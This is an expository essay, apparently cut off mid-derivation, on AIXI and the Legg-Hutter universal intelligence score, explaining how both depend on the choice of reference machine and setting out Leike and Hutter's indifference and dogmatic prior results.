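# AIXI as a standard for general intelligence, and its dependence on a reference machine

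## What AIXI is and where the reference machine comes in

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. AIXI is a formula for ideal behaviour that nobody can run as a program. It assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that some computer program could simulate the world it faces. AIXI treats every world that a program could simulate as a hypothesis and gives simpler worlds more weight. It updates the weights as observations come in, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

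For AIXI, a simpler world is one that a shorter program can simulate. But the length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, much as the length of a text depends on the language it is written in. So AIXI's formula defines a specific agent only once someone has chosen a computer, called the reference machine.

Hutter built AIXI from decision theory and algorithmic information theory. Decision theory covers how to act well when the probabilities of outcomes are known. Algorithmic information theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the programs that produce it. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces it to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966. Solomonoff used the theory to define a method for predicting any sequence that a computer could generate. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial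 Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced the known probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's. The formulas in that paper use the name AIξ, where the Greek letter xi stands for the universal probabilities, and Hutter asked readers to write it as AIXI in plain text. The book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a numerical score for the intelligence of any agent.

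### Agents, environments and value

An agent and its environment take turns. At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random. Formally, it assigns a probability to each observation and reward that could follow a given history and action. It includes the task as well as the world, because it determines the rewards.

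Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show: 0, 1 or 2. It then observes how the coins fell and receives a reward of 1 if it guessed right and 0 if it guessed wrong. Fair coins show one head half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 1/2 per round on average, and "always guess 0" earns 1/4. With biased coins another guess may be best, and the agent can find it by following a policy that keeps count of past results.

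Comparing policies over a long run also requires deciding how much late rewards count. For example, one agent might earn 0.9 on every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average reward of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every step. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

Discounting solves this by giving the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with the weights adding up to a finite total. If each weight is 0.95 times the one before, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 ten steps ahead and just over 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. Such an agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. If the weights are zero from some point on, the agent has a finite lifetime.

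The value of a policy π in an environment μ is the discounted reward that π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V_μ^π = (γ₁·E[r₁] + γ₂·E[r₂] + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here E[rₜ] is the expected reward at step t. A policy that earns 1 forever has value 1, and "always guess 1" has value 1/2 in the coin game under any discounting. One can also ask for the value after some history h, which counts only the rewards still to come. (The 2007 paper does without discount weights and requires that no environment ever pay out more than 1 in total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use explicit weights, as above.)

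An agent that knows its environment can find the best policy by calculation alone. It lists its possible actions, the probability of each response to each action, its possible actions after each response, and so on to the end of its horizon. Then it works backwards, averaging over responses and taking the maximum over actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows how much this method depends on knowing the environment. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial because the rules describe the whole environment, but driving a car stays hard because even writing the problem down is a challenge.

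### Simplicity as program length

An agent that does not know its environment has to spread its belief over many candidate environments, because past observations never narrow them down to one. Intelligence tests contain small versions of this problem, such as finding the number that comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. If k is the position in the sequence, the rule 2k gives 10, but the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor. Building this preference into an agent requires a numerical measure of a rule's simplicity.

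Kolmogorov complexity measures how complex a string is, using a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, with a fixed table of instructions and an unlimited tape for memory. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine when given its description as input, much as an ordinary computer runs any program. If we choose one universal machine U as the reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far more long strings than short programs.

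The complexity of an environment ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. A game with fair coins is therefore a simple environment, although the tosses are unpredictable.

The next step is from complexity to belief. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain Solomonoff's proposal as a way to satisfy both Occam and the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised against discarding any explanation that fits the facts. Every hypothesis keeps some weight, and each extra bit of program length halves it:

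w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

These weights add up to at most 1 because U is defined so that no valid program is the beginning of another.

Another way to define the prior is to run U with a stream of coin tosses as its program and let M(x) be the probability that the output starts with x. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so strings with short programs turn up often. In sequence prediction, M and the weighted sum agree up to a constant factor. Recent papers, such as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), still build the prior this way, relative to one fixed universal machine.

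### The universal mixture, AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

AIXI's model of the world is the average of all candidate environments under these weights:

ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν

ξ is called the universal mixture, and w is called a universal prior. Leike and Hutter use "universal prior" broadly, for any assignment of weights that gives every environment in the class a positive weight and has a total of at most 1. The standard weights are 2^(−K(ν)), and their values depend on the reference machine.

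After a history h, the weight of each environment ν becomes w(ν)·ν(h)/ξ(h), which is its old weight times the probability it assigned to h, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. AIXI needs no other learning rule. If an environment assigned zero probability to something the agent then saw, its weight drops to zero permanently. If it assigned the observations twice the probability that a rival did, its weight relative to that rival doubles.

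Some programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No general test can identify them all in advance, so the class of environments has to include them. For such a program, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1, and probabilities of this kind are called a semimeasure. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter treat semimeasures mainly as a technical device. The class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, with no indication of how close it has come.

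Because of this widening, ξ belongs to the class over which it averages, and several later arguments use this fact. One can therefore use ξ to build new environments. Blending ξ with any other environment in the class gives another universal mixture, as long as ξ has a positive share, however small, and the shares are rational numbers, so that a program can work with them.

AIXI is a policy that has the highest value in ξ after every possible history. It makes the same calculation as an agent that knows its environment, but uses ξ in place of the true environment. Such a policy exists if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum. It may not be unique, because two actions can tie for the highest value.

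For the score, Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They took all computable environments as the range and weighted them by simplicity:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν)·V_ν^π = V_ξ^π

The second equality holds because a policy's expected reward in an average of environments is the average of its expected rewards in each. So a policy's Legg-Hutter score is its value in the universal mixture at the start, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the score use the same reference machine. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it earns reward in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation would score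 higher.

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because both depend on the lengths of the shortest programs for infinitely many environments, and no program can find those lengths in general. Programs can at best approximate AIXI and the score, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm.

AIXI and Υ both depend on U through ξ, whose weights depend on the lengths of programs for U. Yet Hutter called the theory "parameterless" in 2000, and said that the model "(slightly)" depends on the choice of universal machine. The justification for "slightly" is a theorem from the 1960s.

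### What changes when the machine changes

The invariance theorem concerns two universal machines, U and T. It states that there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_T(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes T behave like U. One exists because T is universal. When T is given the interpreter followed by the shortest U-program for x, it produces x. This input is longer than the U-program by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x and is called the compiler constant. The same argument works for an interpreter for T that runs on U, so the complexities of x on the two machines never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

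The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any string, however complex, has complexity 1 on some universal machine, namely one with the string built in. The theorem still holds for that machine, because any interpreter for it on U has to contain the string and is therefore long. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for "reasonable" machines, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines with the string built in as a philosophical nuisance. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but add that in practice it may be more than a theoretical nuisance.

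An example shows the effect that even a modest constant can have. Suppose that on U the shortest program for environment A has 10 bits and the shortest program for environment B has 20, and that each machine needs 15 extra bits to run the other's programs.

A therefore takes at most 25 bits on T, 15 for the interpreter and 10 for its program on U. B similarly takes at most 35 bits, but it may have a much shorter program on T. That program must be at least 5 bits long. If it were shorter, U could run it through its own 15-bit interpreter and produce B in fewer than 20 bits, contradicting the assumption that B takes 20 bits on U. So the theorem allows a machine T on which A takes 25 bits and B takes 5.

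| Environment | Shortest program on U | Weight on U | Shortest program on T | Weight on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 25 bits | about 1/34 million |
| B | 20 bits | about 1/1 million | 5 bits | 1/32 |

On U, A outweighs B by 1,024 to 1. On T, B outweighs A by about a million to 1. Each weight changes by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and the ratio between them changes by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion. Each extra bit of program length halves a weight, so a compiler constant of c bits in both directions lets a single weight change by a factor of up to 2^c and the ratio of two weights by up to 2^(2c). Any constant above 5 bits is enough to reverse the order of A and B. A constant of 100 bits, still a very short program by everyday standards, lets a single weight change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

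### Why a predictor hardly notices

Now suppose A and B are sequences of bits that no one's actions can affect, and the task is to guess each next bit. Solomonoff induction guesses whichever bit ξ gives the higher probability. On a computable sequence x, it makes at most K(x) mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

The mixture ξ includes the true environment with weight 2^(−K(x)), and the true environment gives the actual sequence probability 1. So the probability that ξ gives the actual sequence can never fall below 2^(−K(x)). This probability starts at 1 or below, and each wrong guess at least halves it, because a guess is wrong only when ξ gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less. There can therefore be at most K(x) mistakes.

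If A is the true sequence, the predictor that uses U makes at most 10 mistakes, and the predictor that uses T makes at most 25. If B is true, the limits are 20 and 5. Switching machines changes the relative belief in A and B by a factor of a billion, but it changes the limit by 15 mistakes in total over an endless series of guesses. If A is true, the million-to-one preference that T gives B ends at the first bit where the two sequences differ, because that bit rules out B. Other false hypotheses may then become the most probable, but the limit of 25 includes any mistakes they cause.

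Random environments need a different bound, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. It limits the squared difference between the universal predictor's probability for the next symbol and the true probability. Summed over all steps, the expected total stays below K(μ)·ln 2 plus a constant, where μ is the true environment. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result in favour of Solomonoff prediction for long sequences of low complexity. A 15-bit increase in K(μ) raises the limit on the total by 15·ln 2, about 10.4, however long the sequence is.

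The number of wrong guesses behaves less neatly when chance is involved, since even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will often guess coin tosses wrongly. Hutter compares the two. If the informed predictor can expect E mistakes, the universal predictor can expect at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

more, where H is about K(μ)·ln 2. Suppose that E is 10,000. For an environment of 10 bits the formula allows roughly 530 extra mistakes, and for one of 25 bits roughly 850. The difference between machines is then no longer a fixed number of mistakes, strictly speaking; it can grow with the square root of E. As a share of the informed predictor's mistakes the excess still shrinks towards zero, whichever machine one picks.

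These guarantees do little for a predictor with little time. As Leike and Hutter note, a limit of K(x) mistakes is uninformative for a predictor that makes fewer than K(x) guesses, and a reference machine with a large compiler constant can make K(x) arbitrarily large. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) qualifies this point. The total bound counts mistakes from the start, but the bound on future mistakes depends on the complexity of the environment given the data so far, which can be far lower. A reference machine that assigns the true environment a high complexity therefore does less harm once the data reveal that environment. In one of the paper's cases, the total bound allows a million errors, but a single observation reduces the number still to come to a small constant.

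### From guessing to acting

All of this depends on the next bit being the same whatever the predictor guesses. A wrong guess counts as one mistake, but the predictor still sees the same evidence as it would after a right one. An agent's actions, by contrast, change what happens next, including what the agent gets to see.

Hutter saw the difficulty in the paper that introduced AIXI, and gave two examples. In one, the agent's first choice between two actions permanently determines its reward. One action leads to maximal reward forever and the other to none. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must still choose, and in one of them its choice forfeits all reward, whereas a predictor in the same position would lose only a single point.

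The other example has a large set of possible actions, only one of which ever earns a reward, and the agent can do no better than try them in turn. It can then fail about 2^K(μ) times, whereas a predictor would fail at most K(μ) times. For an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, that means about a million failures instead of 20. Hutter concluded that no useful bound can depend on the complexity of the environment alone, for AIXI or any other unbiased agent. He still expected AIXI to learn every environment of practical relevance in the long run.

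The machines U and T show how the reference machine matters here. Let A and B now be environments with a button. In both, the agent earns 1/2 on every step if it leaves the button alone. Pressing it earns 1 on every later step in A and 0 on every later step in B. If we consider only these two environments, an agent with the weights from U is almost certain that pressing will increase its reward, so it presses. An agent with the weights from T is almost certain that pressing will reduce its reward to 0, so it never presses. A and B produce identical observations until the button is pressed, so nothing this second agent sees will ever change the odds it assigns to them. If A is the true environment, it gives up half the available reward forever. If B is the true environment, the agent with the weights from U gets 0 on every step after it presses.

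A predictor on the wrong machine gets off with 15 more mistakes. Does an agent that acts have any comparable protection?

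## The case for AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence

AIXI's limited protection covers only the agent's predictions about its own future. An agent can predict its future well and still earn far less reward than it could. Researchers who regard AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence accept this, and they begin their case by asking what people mean by intelligence.

### From ten definitions to one score

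Legg and Hutter started with ten definitions of intelligence from psychology. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed judgement and adapting oneself to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham as the ability to solve new problems. Legg and Hutter found that such definitions share three features. An individual deals with something outside itself, it has some kind of goal because it can succeed or fail, and it does not fully know its situation in advance because it has to learn and adapt. They combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

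This definition names no particular ability, whereas a statement signed by 52 experts lists several, including reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat these as means to doing well, since an agent that lacks one of them will do worse in some environments. Their definition also ignores efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. AIXI's position as the upper limit depends on this choice, because a measure that penalized computation might not rank an agent with unlimited computing power highest.

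The agent also has to find out what its goal is. Legg and Hutter use reward to convey the goal, much as animal trainers use food. If a designer built the goal in, each agent would have only one, and instructions in words would work only for agents that understand language.

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be all computable environments, the widest range they could defend. The set of all possible probability rules is too large, because most of them have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have too little structure for any agent to learn. Restricting the set to computable environments avoids the first problem and seems to exclude little of importance. Legg and Hutter point out that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law known to be incomputable.

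An average over infinitely many environments cannot count them all equally, because equal weights would add up to zero or to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments because they regard the preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Intelligence tests reward this preference in their number series questions.

Legg and Hutter argue that a measure of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even if the razor leads to disaster in some environments. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". An intelligent player will have settled on "yes" by the 13th note, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who answers "yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might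 say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer because the evidence supports it.

The universal intelligence measure weights environments by complexity, not difficulty. An environment can be complex but easy if it has a rich structure and gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, so the weight depends on the length of the program for the environment, even if a trivial policy would succeed there.

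The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious grounds for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they note that people differ enormously over what "simple" means. They start instead from decision theory, which rules out an action if some other action does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Many actions usually survive this test, and Dominitz and Manski hold that no single way of choosing among them is optimal, so by that standard there need not be a most intelligent agent.

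However, part of the preference for simplicity requires no belief about the world. If the weights add up to at most 1, at most a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more. One of these has the highest complexity, measured by the length of its shortest program, and every environment more complex than that has a weight below one in a million. Any weighting must therefore give very little weight to sufficiently complex environments. This arithmetic doesn't determine how complex they must be or how to rank the simpler ones. The reference machine determines both, so the objection from Dominitz and Manski still applies, but only where the choice of machine matters.

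Legg and Hutter also checked whether the score ranks simple agents sensibly. One of their test environments gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps statistics on single observations and actions cannot exploit this, but one that records its last two actions can. Another environment is a playground slide with rewards that shrink over time. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward on every step, while climbing gives none and sliding down afterwards gives a large one. A climb and a slide together give more than five times the reward of two steps of rest, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Legg and Hutter argue that longer memory and further planning each raise the score in general, and that the ranking of such simple agents depends little on which natural reference machine is used. Since nobody can compute the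 score, they support the ranking by reasoning about typical environments, without calculated values.

### What AIXI maximises and what it learns

AIXI maximises its average value under the universal prior. As Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

AIXI maximizes average reward across weighted environments, so a simpler agent can still earn more in a particular one. The button from the previous section is an example. With the weights from machine U, pressing it has an expected reward of about 0.999 per step, against 0.5 for leaving it alone, so pressing is the best choice on average. But if B is the true environment, AIXI earns less than an agent that never does anything.

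*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to agents that have no reward signal and instead maximise a utility function over whole histories. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. The case for AIXI therefore extends to many goals that a stream of rewards would express badly.

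The learning guarantee concerns a different quantity. Let π be AIXI's own policy, μ the true environment and h the history so far. Leike and Hutter state the result as

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

as the history grows, with probability 1. The first term is the future reward that AIXI expects from continuing with its policy, and the second is the reward it can in fact expect. So AIXI's forecast of its own success becomes accurate in the long run. The guarantee is on-policy, meaning that it covers only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes.

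The agent with the weights from machine T meets this guarantee. It never presses the button, and it receives exactly the reward of 1/2 per step that it expects. Its forecasts are all correct even if A is the true environment, where pressing the button would have doubled its reward.

Hutter also proved a stronger theorem, about reward. Suppose one policy eventually does as well in every environment of some class as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Then an agent that plans with a mixture over that class will too. Legg and Hutter cite this theorem as evidence of AIXI's power, and note that it covers bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown odds), classification, and decision problems in which the agent can always get back to where it was.

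The theorem does not cover the class of all computable environments, because no policy comes to act optimally in every one of them. Hutter's pair of environments from 2000, in which the first action determines all later reward, shows this. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore attributes the result to "a variant" of AIXI. Researchers conjectured that AIXI itself would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it does not do so for some choices of universal prior.

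### The endpoint of a continuum

The most recent full statement of the case is *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised. The coauthors include Hutter and Legg, and almost all of them work at Google DeepMind. They discuss how AI might develop after it reaches human level, and use AIXI to describe where that development could end.

One proposal places machine intelligence on a continuum measured by the Legg-Hutter score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum, which increasingly strong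 systems could approach but never reach because AIXI is incomputable.

Genewein and colleagues use the score to treat AGI and ASI as regions on a scale, without exact borders. They say that they do not mean it literally, so nobody has to calculate it for a given system. The score also gives them a second way to reason about superintelligence, besides extrapolating from today's systems. Extrapolation could mislead because future systems may work very differently, but a theoretical upper limit applies to any superintelligence, however it is built.

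Proponents of AIXI compare the theory with thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. They use the comparison to answer the complaint that AIXI is useless because nobody can run it, since a theory of limits can be informative without being a construction plan. The comparison fits less well in one respect, because AIXI's limit depends on the weights that a chosen reference machine gives to environments, while the limit on an engine's efficiency depends on measurable temperatures.

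A trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of data, while AIXI starts with none. Genewein and colleagues therefore advise comparing AIXI with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, and judging both by their average performance over a lifetime of learning. Anyone comparing AIXI with an already trained model should first give AIXI the same training data.

Even then, they allow that a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. But they hold that AIXI is guaranteed to outperform it eventually as the set of tasks broadens towards the full Legg-Hutter average.

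This guarantee depends on how closely the test's weights match w. Suppose AIXI's score exceeds a rival's by δ, and someone tests both on tasks with weights slightly different from w. The two agents' values in any one environment differ by at most 1, so AIXI still wins if the weights differ from w by less than δ in total. If δ is only 0.001, the rival may stay ahead until the total difference falls below 0.001.

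As the test broadens, its task weights also have to approach those from U. A test designer could add tasks forever without this happening, for example by adding only tasks that people care about. If the weights approach those from T instead, the AIXI built on T is guaranteed to win.

The choice of machine is "often considered irrelevant" in the limit but "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance" in practice. As a remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This is sensible advice for someone building a system, but it relies on the data for much of what the prior was supposed to provide. Genewein and colleagues also maintain that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles support giving shorter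 programs more weight, but they don't determine which machine's programs to measure.

### Three meanings of "gold standard"

Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, although it is a relative theory. Whether a relative theory can be a gold standard depends on what "gold standard" means. Researchers use AIXI as a standard in at least three ways.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as what the score measures. They compare this with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity that a program could exploit. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but defining randomness by a set of tests would be worse, because someone could then construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that the right response to an incomputable definition of intelligence is likewise to keep the definition and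 look for better tests.

The comparison with randomness is a good defence against the charge of incomputability, but it is weaker on the choice of reference machine. An infinite sequence is random if the complexity of its first n bits never falls more than some constant below n. Changing the reference machine changes only the constant, so every machine classifies the same sequences as random. However, Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine.

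One can accept that no agent exceeds AIXI's value in ξ while doubting that this score captures intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mainly use AIXI as an upper bound of this kind. The bound holds for every reference machine, but its value and the version of AIXI that attains it depend on the machine. Anyone who uses the bound to argue that machines could go far beyond human ability must also show that humans score well below it, and Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how high a human would score.

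The third use of AIXI is as a design to approximate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI a gold standard that practical general-purpose programs "should aim for". This engineering claim does not follow from the upper bound. A program might score almost as high as AIXI while working in a completely different way, for instance by looking up its actions in a huge table. Legg and Hutter would call such a program intelligent too, since they judge only performance.

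The evidence for AIXI as a design is mixed. Hutter constructed AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most l bits and t computation steps, and argued that it outperforms every other agent within the same limits. Its running time grows as t·2^l, so allowing programs of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10³⁰. MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that needs far less computation, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, but they say that training a large model to predict text approximates universal prediction, and that adding planning to such a predictor follows AIXI's design.

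### Is AIXI's top score a matter of definition?

Hutter claimed in 2003 that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One objection is that this claim is circular. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest value in ξ, and a policy's score is its value in ξ, so no agent can score higher than AIXI by definition.

The history of the score strengthens the suspicion. Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proves in one line that AIXI has the maximal score and remarks that this is not surprising, given how Legg and Hutter defined the score. He also shows that "balanced Pareto optimality", another property that Hutter had proved for AIXI, is equivalent to having the maximal score, so the two results count as one.

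The same statement would be true of any weights. If someone put 99.9% of the weight on chess, the agent that maximised the resulting average would play almost perfect chess, and no agent would score higher by that measure. Some critics, such as Edmonds, have objected that a "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Such theorems show that no method beats any other on average if all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that their environments do not count equally, which also shows how much depends on the weights. If all sequences of 100 bits had equal weight, for example, every predictor would get half the bits right on average.

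Hutter accepts that AIXI is optimal by construction, but replies that statisticians accept this kind of optimality elsewhere. In a bandit problem, a Bayesian assigns a uniform prior to each machine's unknown odds and works out the choices with the highest expected winnings, and many people call the result optimal. Laplace's rule for predicting repeated trials comes from the same kind of prior. After 3 wins in 4 trials, it gives a probability of 4/6 for another win. Hutter replaces the uniform prior with the weights 2^(−K(ν)).

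The analogy is fair, but these solutions too are optimal only for someone who accepts the prior. A gambler whose prior amounts to having already seen 100 extra wins would put the probability at 104/106. For a predictor, this disagreement fades with more data, and after 7,500 wins in 10,000 trials both priors would give a probability of about 0.75. AIXI's weights need not converge like this, because the agent's actions affect which data it gets.

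Legg and Hutter have a better reply, which is that they derived their score from informal definitions of intelligence, and the psychologists whose definitions they collected had never heard of AIXI. If the steps from those definitions to the score are sound, it does not matter that AIXI inspired the formula, and AIXI's top score follows from an independent account of intelligence. The result is then modest but has some content, since a best policy exists and needs only Bayesian updating and planning, with no separate rule for when to explore. But the case for calling that policy the most intelligent depends entirely on those steps, and the least secure is the step from "a wide range of environments" to one particular set of weights.

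Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment avoid the circularity, because that agent's performance does not depend on ξ. The on-policy guarantee also avoids it, because the true environment determines whether AIXI's forecasts are right. But this guarantee holds equally for the agent that never presses the button, so it cannot show that AIXI acts well.

Hutter also described AIXI as "unbiased." Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation because it belongs to no culture or species, but they acknowledged that the reference machine brings some bias back. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They had no theorem to support this, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that no such result holds for universal machines in general.

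## The theorems that make AIXI depend on its reference machine

An invariance theorem for AIXI would guarantee that changing the reference machine reduces the agent's reward by only a limited amount, just as it causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter presented their proof that no such theorem can hold at the Conference on Learning Theory in Paris in July 2015, and described their results as "entirely negative". The proofs are short. In most of them, Leike and Hutter add one carefully chosen environment to a universal mixture, give it most of the weight, and work out which policy is now best.

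### Adding an environment to the mixture

This method works because the definition of a universal prior demands so little. Take a universal mixture ξ and any environment ρ from the class AIXI considers, and blend them:

ξ' = q·ξ + q'·ρ

Here q and q' are rational numbers that add up to at most 1, and q is greater than 0. In the blend, each environment has q times its old weight, and ρ has an extra q'. Every environment therefore still has a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The blend also stays within AIXI's class, because a program that approaches the probabilities of ξ and ρ from below can approach those of ξ' too. These are the only conditions for a universal mixture, so ξ' is one.

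The weight q' can be very large. If q is 0.001 and q' is 0.999, a single environment holds 99.9% of the weight, and an agent that plans with this mixture is still an AIXI. The other environments have a thousandth of their former weight, as if each of their programs had become 10 bits longer. A predictor would make at most about 10 more mistakes as a result, but an agent can lose nearly all of its reward.

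### A machine on which no action matters

Suppose AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter turn a universal machine U into a machine U' on which every program must begin with a key of m bits. At each step, U' flips the agent's action if the corresponding key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0, then passes the result to the rest of the program. U' is universal because a key of all zeros leaves every action unchanged, so the rest of the program runs as it would on U.

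With a lifetime of two steps there are four keys: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the program behind the key receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, respectively. If the agent plays 1 twice, the program receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. These are the same four sequences, and the keys have equal weight, so the probabilities of the observations and rewards are the same whatever the agent does.

Learning doesn't help either, because even if the agent learns the first bit of the key from the first step, the second bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

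Every policy therefore has the same value in this mixture, which Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior. Since AIXI is any policy with the highest value, every policy counts as an AIXI, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Every policy also has the same Legg-Hutter score, so the maximum and minimum scores are equal. The proof is similar for more than two actions. The machine arranges them in a circle and shifts the agent's choice by an amount given in the key.

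The construction's obvious weakness is that the key must be as long as the agent's life. For an agent that lives for 1,000 steps, every program on U' is more than 1,000 bits long. If the agent lived longer, its later actions would reach the program unscrambled and would matter again. So the indifference prior shows that universality alone does not give AIXI any preferences, but it requires a strange machine built for one lifetime.

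### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for an agent with an endless future, and it makes AIXI follow a specific policy. The dogma can be any computable policy π, however foolish. As long as the agent follows π, an environment ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the agent's first deviation onwards, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The policy has to be computable because the program for ν must check each action against it.

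The dogmatic prior blends this environment with the original mixture:

ξ' = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. By the argument above, ξ' is a universal mixture.

A reference machine with this prior is easy to describe. Let ε be 1/16, and let U be the machine that gives ξ. On the new machine, a program that starts with 0 runs the rest of its bits on U, but with the trap added, so that any deviation from π leads to zero reward. A program that starts with 10000 runs the rest of its bits on U without the trap. Every program for an ordinary world is only five bits longer than it was on U. But the same world with the trap takes four fewer bits than the ordinary version, so it is 16 times as probable. On U, the ordinary version would normally be more probable, because a program for the version with the trap would have to describe both π and the trap.

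Now suppose that AIXI plans with ξ' and has obeyed π throughout a history h. Then ν(h) and ξ(h) are equal, and the usual updating rule gives ν a weight of

½·ξ(h) / (½·ξ(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)) = 1 / (1 + ε)

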